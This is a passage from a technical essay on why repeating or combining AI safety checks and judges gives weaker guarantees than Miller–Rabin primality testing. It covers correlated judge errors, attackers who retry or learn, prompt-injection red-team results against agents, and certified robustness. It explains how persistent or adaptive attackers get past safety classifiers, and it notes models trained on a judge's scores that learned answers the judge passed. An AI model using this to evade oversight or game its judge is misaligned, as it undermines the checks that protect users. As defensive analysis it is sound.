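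The instructions that a developer gives the judge are another source of shared error. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes an experiment with twelve versions of a safety judge's instructions. Rewording them without changing their structure or framing changed the share of answers judged harmful by 10.8 percentage points on average. If a developer uses the same wording for every run, the errors it causes can recur each time. Randomly choosing a new wording for each run would make some of those errors independent, though it wouldn't catch a prompt that the judge misses under every wording.

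### How much verdicts change between runs

Many safety checks give nearly the same verdicts every time. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran content-moderation checks five times each, mostly at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. One check, omni-moderation, caught 74.1% of 1,100 harmful prompts, and this rate varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between runs.

Because the detection rate is so stable, repeating the check would help little. If every harmful prompt had the same 26% chance of being missed, the rate would typically vary by about 1.3 points from run to run. A variation of only 0.1 points means that the check catches most prompts almost every time and misses most of the others almost every time. Five runs would therefore still miss about a quarter of the harmful prompts, far more than the 0.1% expected if each prompt had a 26% chance of being missed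 on every run.

Judges on other tasks show a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases where an AI agent had left part of its work undone. It judged eight times whether the agent in each case admitted this, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0, asking which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict flipped 4.9% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on items where its ten verdicts were not all the same. These figures imply that all ten verdicts agreed on nearly 90% of items. The most stable judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, flipped 0.13% of the time.

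A developer can add randomness by raising the temperature, but the verdicts may still not vary on the prompts where variation is needed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured two judges on 29 tasks at temperature 1. Their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average, though one judge's flipped 56% of the time on one reasoning question. Because one flag is enough to block a prompt, extra runs help catch harmful prompts on which the verdict varies, but not those the judge consistently gets wrong.

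Taking a majority vote over the runs can make the check less accurate. If a judge is wrong about an item 60% of the time, a majority of five independent runs is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 41 runs is wrong about 90% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work by Bahuguna showing that such voting can make results worse on hard questions. Looking for inconsistent answers across runs is also an unreliable way to detect errors. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Tan and colleagues found that methods based on this approach do worse than chance when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

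### Panels of different judges

Several different models may still make the same mistakes as one another, so asking all of them can help less than expected. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. There were 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

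Kohli summarised the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate is about as uncertain as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and ρ = 0.39, this is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used the same formula for judges that pick the better of two answers. They also tested three more recent frontier models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), partly on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives figures for a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked product descriptions for online shops.

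| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety dataset | 3 frontier models | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The last column describes how much information an average of the votes contains. It doesn't give the chance that every judge misses the same harmful prompt, which matters more when one flag is enough to block the prompt.

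Part of this correlation could come from items that are hard for everyone. To check this, Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them and calculated how accurate the panel would be if the models' errors were independent within each group. The real panel was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below the calculated accuracy. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the open-weight models failed. Adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between frontier models on one dataset and slightly lowered it on the safety dataset.

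So frontier models share errors on items that people, or weaker models, do not find especially hard. The items may still be hard for frontier models in particular, perhaps because developers train these models on similar data, but neither study identifies the cause. An adversary who knows which prompts get past the whole panel can use them without knowing the cause.

The evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different companies makes their errors less correlated. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of judges from the same model family, against 0.34 for judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each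 other.

Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. Errors by frontier and open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best frontier models alone. A panel with more independent judges can still make worse decisions because weaker judges can outvote better ones.

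### When a second, different check helps

Littlewood and colleagues also worked out when a second check does better than repeating the first. Let q_A(x) and q_B(x) be the miss probabilities of checks A and B. If their runs are independent for each prompt, the chance that both miss a randomly drawn harmful prompt is

E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

The covariance is positive if the prompts that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two checks do better together than independent checks would. An earlier paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, had shown that developing program versions by different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Littlewood and colleagues thought a negative covariance was probably unrealistic for program versions but more plausible for fault-finding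 methods, because testers can choose ones that target different faults. Programmers do something similar when they add a Lucas test to Miller–Rabin.

In the earlier example, check A always misses 1% of harmful prompts and misses the others 10% of the time. Suppose check B has the same miss rates, but the 1% it always misses are different prompts. Ten runs of A still miss about 1% of harmful prompts. Five runs of A and five of B miss about 0.00002%, and even the best prompt an adversary could choose gets past all ten runs with probability 1 in 100,000. But if half of the prompts that A always misses are also always missed by B, the combined runs miss about 0.5%, and the adversary only has to find one of those shared prompts.

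An overlap of about half is realistic. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers in a test set, or 11.2%. Another check, Llama-Guard-3, missed 10.9% of the harmful answers. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3 of Jev's 30, but it missed 15. Using both checks would have cut Jev's confident misses from 11.2% to 5.6%, a worthwhile reduction, but independent errors would have cut them to 1.2%. A third check, WildGuard, missed 16 of the 30.

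The researchers also used Jev's scores to train language models. Afterwards they showed ten harmful answers from this training, all of which Jev had confidently passed, to several language-model judges, including frontier models. No judge caught more than one. The sample is small, and the answers may have been unusually deceptive because the training rewarded answers that Jev passed. But an adversary also looks for whatever gets past the check.

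*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on answers from red-teaming. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too. For three judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on such answers. The overall figures are low partly because the study kept only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful. The fall is still evidence that the same answers are hard for different judges.

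### False alarms

Unlike the Miller–Rabin test, a safety check can reject inputs it should accept. If each run has a 1% chance of a false alarm and one flag is enough to block a prompt, five independent runs block 4.9% of harmless prompts, and forty runs block about a third.

That figure assumes that every harmless prompt has the same 1% chance of being flagged on each run. If the check instead always flagged the same 1% of harmless prompts and never the rest, forty runs would still block only 1%. When errors are consistent, repeating the check adds no false alarms, but it also catches no more harmful prompts. Repetition has the most effect when verdicts vary from run to run, and then false alarms increase along with catches.

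A service can reduce false alarms by blocking a prompt only after several flags. Suppose it runs the check forty times and requires five flags. With a 1% false-alarm rate per run, it blocks only about one harmless prompt in 20,000, and it still catches practically every harmful prompt with q = 0.1. But a harmful prompt with q = 0.9 gets through 63% of the time, compared with 1.5% when one flag is enough. If the check always flagged harmful prompts more often than harmless ones by some fixed margin, enough runs with a suitable threshold would make both kinds of error rare. Nobody has proved such a margin for a real check, and an adversary will look for prompts that fall short of it.

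Judge errors also distort the attack success rates that red-teamers report. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful answers that the judge counts as harmful, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected attack success rate, when each attack gets one attempt and the judge's error rates are the same for all prompts, as

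E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed equally often (α = 0.5) and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the expected attack success rate, as scored by the judge, is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second, because the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first, and a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the second. They also point to a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

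More testing doesn't remove this bias, which is worst when real failures are rare. If one attack in 10,000 succeeds, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01, the expected reported success rate is about 1%, and fewer than one in a hundred of the reported successes is real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that human labellers checked 6,642 answers an automated judge had called harmful and agreed about only 1,437 of them.

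Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning messages that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. Running a fast filter forty times doesn't get around the result, because the forty runs together count as one filter, and the theorem covers it as long as the total running time stays well below the model's. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, so the theorem doesn't show that filters for today's models must fail, but it does rule out a general proof that every model has a fast filter with a low miss probability on all harmful prompts and few false alarms.

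## Attackers who can try many times

Running a safety check forty times limits the chance that any one bad input gets through, because the input has to pass every run. But an attacker who fails can usually submit again and needs only one success, so the chance that at least one bad input gets through rises with each submission.

### How the chances add up

A bad input that one run misses with probability q gets past t independent runs with probability q^t. If the attacker makes k submissions and the tester draws fresh randomness for each, the chance of at least one success is

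1 − (1 − q^t)^k

This is at most k × q^t, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

For Miller–Rabin with random bases, q is at most 1/4. The table shows the worst case, a composite with as many liars as the theorem allows.

| Rounds | Chance for one submission | Chance for 50 submissions | Chance for a million submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
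| 2 | 1 in 16 | 96% | practically 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 4.8% | practically 100% |
| 15 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 1,070 |
| 40 | 1 in 10^24 | 1 in 2 × 10^22 | 1 in 10^18 |

At forty rounds, the chance that any of a trillion submissions gets through is below 10^−12. A tester who expects that many can compensate with only twenty more rounds, because a trillion is slightly less than 4^20. With sixty rounds, the chance is below 2^−80.

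The first row describes OpenSSL's old default for 2,048-bit numbers. Albrecht and colleagues pointed out that a modest chance of passing per submission can be enough for a dishonest server. If a program silently rejects bad Diffie–Hellman numbers and waits for new ones, the server can keep sending bad sets until one passes.

Allowing unlimited retries breaks the fifth premise of the 4^−t bound, which is that one failed round rejects the object and the tester decides how many rounds to run. The program still sets the number of rounds per submission, but the sender chooses the number of submissions, so a composite gets through if it passes all t rounds in any one of them.

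Safety checks are more exposed, because nobody has proved an upper limit on q for them. If each run misses a harmful prompt 90% of the time, the prompt gets past all forty runs only 1.5% of the time. But an attacker who submits it 200 times has a 95% chance of getting it through at least once.

### An argument against randomness

A tester might do better without fresh randomness if it gives a persistent attacker a new chance each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made this argument about image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people would still label it the same way. Several well-known defences add random noise to the image before classifying it, and many researchers thought the randomness itself made the classifier harder to fool.

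Suppose a randomised classifier labels a particular image correctly with probability p on each attempt. It gets the image right N times in a row with probability p^N, so if p is 0.99, it gets all 100 of 100 attempts right only 37% of the time. If the developer instead chooses the noise once and reuses it, the classifier has the same expected accuracy on a first attempt, but its answer to a given image never changes, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image again.

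Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker needs no skill or knowledge of the classifier, only a way to resubmit the same image with little effort or risk.

They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They tested randomised smoothing, a defence that makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one and takes the most common label. (It can also give certificates of correctness, which is a separate use of randomness.) They classified 100,000 noisy copies of every test image and shuffled the results into groups, each representing one use of the defence. From these they calculated how often each image would be classified correctly on every one of a given number of attempts. The randomised version did worse than the fixed one at every group size, including the 100 copies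 its inventors had used, and its accuracy kept falling as the number of attempts grew.

This attacker only repeats the same image. An attacker with full access to the classifier can tailor the image to it, and fixed noise might make that easier. Lucas and colleagues therefore compared fixed and random versions of three defences against such attackers. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the defence used five or more copies. For a second defence, their results were nearly identical.

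The third defence uses an image-generating model to clean each noisy image. Under attack, it classified 88% of images correctly with random noise, 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. With three alternating patterns, it matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of the protection comes from the cleaning. That is true, but removing the randomness altogether still caused a large drop in accuracy, of 21 percentage points.

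They also argue that fixed defences are easier to evaluate. A fixed classifier gives the same result for an image every time, so a tester can run each image once and search systematically through the images close to the original. A randomised classifier may fail on an image only once in a hundred runs. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 runs on that image without a failure to rule out such a failure rate with 95% confidence.

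### Why random bases still protect

In primality testing, adversaries could construct composites that always passed when the bases were fixed or predictable, and choosing the bases at random prevented this. Both results are correct, but the attackers can change different things.

Fixing the randomness stops an attacker who can only repeat one input, but it does much less against one who can choose from many. Suppose a program gave each number two fixed bases. About one in sixteen of the worst composites would pass, so an adversary could send a different one each time and succeed about as quickly as by repeating one composite against fresh random bases. If the bases were also public, the adversary could search privately for a composite that was certain to pass, as the researchers did with GNU GMP.

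Image classifiers also lack anything like Rabin's bound. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of the noisy copies of an image correctly and gives the rest one particular wrong label. A majority vote over 101 copies is wrong about 2% of the time, so an attacker who tries a hundred times has an almost 90% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,001 copies, the vote is wrong less than once in a billion attempts. More copies solve the problem for this image, as more rounds do for a composite number. But for another image, the classifier may split 50–50 between the right label and a wrong one, and then adding copies doesn't help. Rabin's bound rules out such borderline cases in primality testing.

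A program could also combine the two approaches by calculating its bases from n and a secret key. It would give the same answer every time it received the same number, so resubmitting a composite would not help an attacker, and nobody without the key could search privately for a composite that passes. As long as the calculated bases were indistinguishable from random ones, each new composite would still have a chance of at most 4^−t of passing. GMP also calculated its bases from n, but without a secret key.

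### Equal averages, different prompts

Language models usually draw their answers at random, so an attacker can get a new chance by asking again. Chouldechova and colleagues measured how much this matters in two versions of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. They tested 100 harmful prompts under 49 different settings for how the software draws answers, and collected 49 answers to each prompt under each setting.

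The average chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose considerably as the settings became more random. At the less random settings, many prompts had almost no chance of success. More randomness raised the chance slightly above zero for some of these prompts and lowered it for others that had started higher, so the average barely changed. An attacker with 49 attempts benefits far more from those small increases than from a high chance on a prompt that would have succeeded anyway.

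Models with the same average rate of harmful answers can behave very differently. In each of three hypothetical models, a single answer to a randomly chosen prompt has a 20% chance of being harmful.

| How the prompts differ | Prompts that succeed within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% always succeed, 80% never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% always succeed, 40% succeed one time in four, 50% never do | 20% | 48% | 50% |
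| Every prompt succeeds one time in five | 20% | 89% | 99.999% |

Because some cases are harder than others, repeating a safety check leaves a residual failure rate above the naive estimate. Differences between prompts also keep an attacker's success rate below the naive estimate when the attacker repeats randomly chosen prompts, because many of the repeats go to prompts that never work. An attacker who can choose the prompt avoids these wasted attempts.

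In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 2 model 160 prompts from an earlier comparison of attacks and sampled fifty answers to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was judged harmful. The earlier study had reported 31% on the same model with one answer per prompt, but it used a different judge. If every prompt had a 31% chance of success on each attempt, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in fifty attempts, so the prompts must have differed a great deal. Many of the 160 prompts were not really harmful, so the 83% is better evidence about the effect of repeated attempts than about how much danger they pose.

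The best attack in the earlier comparison had a reported success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60% on this model. Asking the plain question fifty times therefore did about as well as much more elaborate methods. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack and counts the best of many attempts first show that it beats simple repetition.

They also found a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for a method given 392 attempts per goal and 31% for a method given one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so those figures can't show which method is better.

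### Success after one attempt and after many

Some developers now publish attackers' success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's account of its tests on a model) for Claude Mythos 5 describes tests of whether an outsider could take control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the outsider's instructions instead of the user's. The security company Gray Swan ran the tests with attacks that had worked on several models.

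A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of three Claude models. Over 100 attempts, at least one succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was thus twice as likely as Mythos 5 to fail within 100 attempts, a difference the single-attempt rates did not show.

By September 2026, Anthropic had moved to a harder set of tests, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The last column below gives the success rate expected after 15 attempts if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. Each rate is a range because Anthropic rounded the single-attempt rates.

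| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 7.9–9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.1–6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.7–2.2% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. Most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

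For Fable 5 and Opus 5, attackers' success rate rose more slowly with repeated attempts than it would have if each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Fable 5.1 failed within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% of the time in coding tasks, and never when it used other tools.

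The effect is clearer in tests where an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier models. The figures are for models without extra safeguards.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success, if all were equally hard | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
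| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

In the Opus 5 test, Anthropic's classifiers redirected 57% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the results in that row are for a mixture of two models. In a separate test with 14 computer-use scenarios, Opus 5 failed five times in 2,800 attempts, and all five failures were in the same scenario. If each failure had been equally likely in any scenario, the chance of all five being in the same one would have been about 1 in 38,000.

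An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern at higher rates. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against it in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by then. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts.

These rates depend on the attacker as well as the model. When Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and every scenario had at least one success. Anthropic thinks this attacker had a large advantage over a real one because it was trained on the test scenarios. Still, a measured rate applies only to the attacker that the tester used, unlike a worst-case bound, which would have covered both attackers.

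Extra safeguards reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from about 91% of attempts to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. An attacker with 200 attempts is hardly worse off at the lower rate.

### Attackers who learn

The formula 1 − (1 − q^t)^k assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. An attacker who learns from those attempts can do better. Tava (2026) studied this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, using a language model trained to attack another. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a judge marked the successes, and training made the model more likely to write attacks like the successful ones.

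The attempts were not independent, because an attack succeeded more often if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. The difference was 13 to 14 percentage points over iterations 2 to 12, and 10 to 14 points after that. It was about the same whether or not the defending model was also being trained.

Training the attacker raised its success rate much more than giving it seven extra attempts. Before training, the first attack worked on 4% of a separate set of 26 requests, and at least one of eight attacks worked on 23%. After 24 iterations, the first attack worked on 50% to 96% of them, depending on the version of the experiment, and at least one of eight worked on all of them. These tests used the defending model from before any training.

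As the attacks became more successful, they became more alike. Tava measured how much the attacks on the same request differed in meaning, and by the last iteration this variety had fallen to between 52% and 71% of its original level. In two of the three versions, more than 80% of the attacks in the final iterations began with the same four words. Tava ran each version only once, with small models and a single judge, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat.

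This narrowing is a problem for developers. A red team that uses such an attacker may report many thousands of attempts, most of which test nearly the same weakness. If the developer fixes that weakness and the attempts then fail, the rule of three gives far too low an upper limit on the failure rate, as it does for reworded copies of one prompt.

### Fresh and reused randomness

Computer scientists distinguish an oblivious adversary, who chooses the whole sequence of inputs in advance, from an adaptive adversary, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier results. The difference matters especially for streaming algorithms, which process more data than they can store and keep only a small random summary.

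Suppose a website estimates its number of different visitors each day. It picks a random 1% of all possible account numbers, counts only the visitors in that sample and multiplies by 100. This works well for any sequence of visitors fixed before the sample is drawn. But if the website displays the estimate and uses the same sample every day, an adversary with many accounts can note which ones raise the estimate and send only those the next day. The website would then count 1,000 visitors as 100,000. Drawing a new sample every day would make the adversary's notes useless.

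*How Robust Are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2013) proves that this weakness affects a large class of streaming algorithms, those that summarize data as weighted sums with weights drawn once at the start. With a feasible number of adaptive queries, an adversary can find data for which the algorithm's estimate of a basic quantity is badly wrong.

*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) shows how to repair many such algorithms. One method keeps several summaries, each with its own randomness. The algorithm publishes a new estimate only when the old one has become noticeably inaccurate, and then switches to a summary that has not influenced any earlier output. The adversary's observations therefore depend on randomness that the algorithm has already discarded.

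Miller–Rabin has this protection automatically if it draws fresh bases for each run. Whatever the adversary has seen, including the bases from every earlier run, the next composite passes with a probability of at most 4^−t. The probability that at least one of k submissions passes is therefore at most k × 4^−t, even if the adversary adapts.

The design with a secret key gives the same number the same bases every time. Until the first success, every composite gets the answer "composite". The adversary could have planned for those identical answers in advance, so adapting to them doesn't help, and the limit k × 4^−t still applies. But once a composite has passed, it will pass every time, for anyone who sends it, until the program changes its key. With fresh bases, the same composite would almost certainly fail the next time.

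A language model has both kinds of randomness. The software draws each answer at random, but the model's weights come from a single round of training and stay the same for every user. A prompt that works 30% of the time today will work about 30% of the time tomorrow, and an attacker can use today's results to find a better one. Repeated draws therefore protect against adaptation only if somebody has shown that an attack has a small chance of success for every prompt.

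### Limits on attempts

A developer who can't make each attempt unlikely enough to succeed can try to limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has at most a 0.1% chance of success and an attacker gets only ten, the total risk is at most 1%. The attempts don't need to be independent for this bound to hold, but the 0.1% limit must apply to the attacker's best prompt at every attempt, including the later ones.

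Detection works as a limit too. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure has a probability d of getting the attacker's account blocked. The chance of a success before the block is

s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

If s is 0.1% and d is 10%, this is about 1%, no matter how long the attacker keeps trying. If s is 1/16, with the same d, it is 40%. Even in the first case, an attacker with a hundred accounts would have a better than even chance of succeeding, so blocking mainly makes attacks more expensive.

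Limits on attempts per account or target also don't stop attackers who try each of many targets once. Anthropic notes that the same malicious content can reach a thousand users' agents. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of following it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Limits are much easier to apply in primality testing. A prime never fails a Miller–Rabin round, so a program that expects primes can cut off a sender after one failure without ever cutting off someone who sends only primes. If a safety check had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one message from about three quarters of harmless users who each sent 140 messages. A developer who blocked accounts after one flag would soon lose most harmless users, so real services have to allow some flagged messages, and attackers can use that allowance too.

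## Guarantees that hold for every input

Limiting an attacker's attempts works only if the success rate of the attacker's best prompt also has a known upper bound. Rabin's theorem gives such a bound for composite numbers. Researchers have proved similar bounds for AI models, but only for inputs very close to a given input or for tasks with a particular algebraic structure. In other cases, developers have to measure how much work it takes to find a failure.

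### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the defence that takes the most common label over many noisy copies of an image, also has a proven guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an adversary must change an image before that label can change.

Suppose a classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photo "cat". The adversary alters the photo slightly, and the tester then adds noise to the altered version. The noisy copies of the two photos are like two clouds of points that largely overlap, so a classifier that says "cat" for 99% of the first cloud must also say it for much of the second. Cohen and colleagues found the classifier for which this share drops fastest. Its boundary between labels is a flat surface at right angles to the adversary's change. Even for that classifier, the share in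 the second cloud is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here p is the share in the first cloud, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and d is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve's area to the left of the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

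"Cat" stays the most common label as long as its share is above one half. If p_A is the share of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. R is the certified radius. A tester who knows only p_A can take p_B to be 1 − p_A, which gives R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a share of 99% gives a radius of 1.16 and a share of 60% gives 0.13.

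Within the radius, this supplies the missing first premise. In the example, at least 90.8% of the noisy copies keep the label "cat" after any change of size 0.5, even one chosen by an adversary. A majority vote over 101 copies is then wrong with probability below 10^-24, about the same bound as forty rounds of Miller–Rabin. The tester needs a vote because a single copy with another label proves nothing. Near the edge of the radius, the share of copies that keep the label falls towards one half, and a program may have to abstain.

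The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows everything about the classifier except the noise. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state that the tester must draw fresh noise for every query and that the adversary must not know this noise when choosing how to change the input. The Miller–Rabin bound likewise requires fresh random bases that the adversary doesn't know when choosing the number to be tested.

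Rabin's bound of one quarter is known in advance for every composite, whereas a tester has to estimate p_A separately for each image. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the label and 100,000 more to estimate the share of copies given that label, and accepted a 0.1% chance that the radius they reported was too large. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, up to 0.007% of all possible copies could still have another label, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. That limits the radius to about 3.8σ, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 4.3σ. Reducing the chance of error is easier, because when all the copies agree, about eight times as many would lower it from 0.1% to 2^−80 for the same radius.

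### How few inputs the certificate covers

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Certifying one photo took 110 seconds. For each radius, the table shows the result from the noise level that worked best.

| Certified radius | Photos labelled correctly and certified | Photos labelled correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
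| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of size 1 can turn one colour value from black to full brightness, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Shifting all of them by 8 steps would be hard to see, but that change has a size of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the photo harder to recognise. A better proof couldn't give a larger radius without further knowledge of the classifier, because Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same shares gives a different answer.

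The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the classifier wrongly labels the original photo a dog, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every altered version it covers.

According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, certifying an input usually takes around 2,000 runs of the classifier. They replaced most of these runs with a shorter test, calibrated on a sample of images. In one ImageNet experiment with a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs each, and the shorter test certified 56% with 51 runs each. However, the shorter test's guarantee holds only on average. Over many images, at most 5% may pass the test even though an adversary has changed their label. The adversary can choose any small change to each image, but the images themselves must come from the same distribution as the sample. An adversary who can also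 choose the images could send only those on which the test is wrong.

### Certificates for text

Adding noise to a prompt is harder than adding it to a photo. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* points out that text has no direct counterpart to the Gaussian noise used for images, and describes choosing a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" as an open problem. Most researchers delete or replace words at random.

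*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) randomly deletes words from copies of a text, removing a larger share from longer texts. Its certificates cover every way of inserting, deleting or substituting a given number of words, with 95% confidence, and require 5,000 runs of the classifier per text. These figures come from tests that deleted at least 95% of the words in each copy.

| Task | Average length in words | Edits covered, on average | Accuracy with smoothing | Accuracy without |
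|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Yelp reviews | 134 | 1.4 | 48% | 69% |
| Judging IMDB film reviews | 231 | 4.3 | 85% | 93% |
| Detecting spam | 228 | 11.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Detecting unreliable news | 270 | 9.6 | 96% | 99% |

Spam detection does best, probably because a few leftover words are often enough to recognise spam. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 copies with synonyms swapped in, and its certificates cover an average of 1.2 to 3.5 replaced words. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends smoothing to whole conversations, with a default budget of five edits in its synthetic tests.

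An attacker who wants a harmful answer has no reason to stay within twelve edits of any particular text. The same request can be written in thousands of ways that share hardly any words. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a "syntactic surrogate" for whether two texts mean the same thing.

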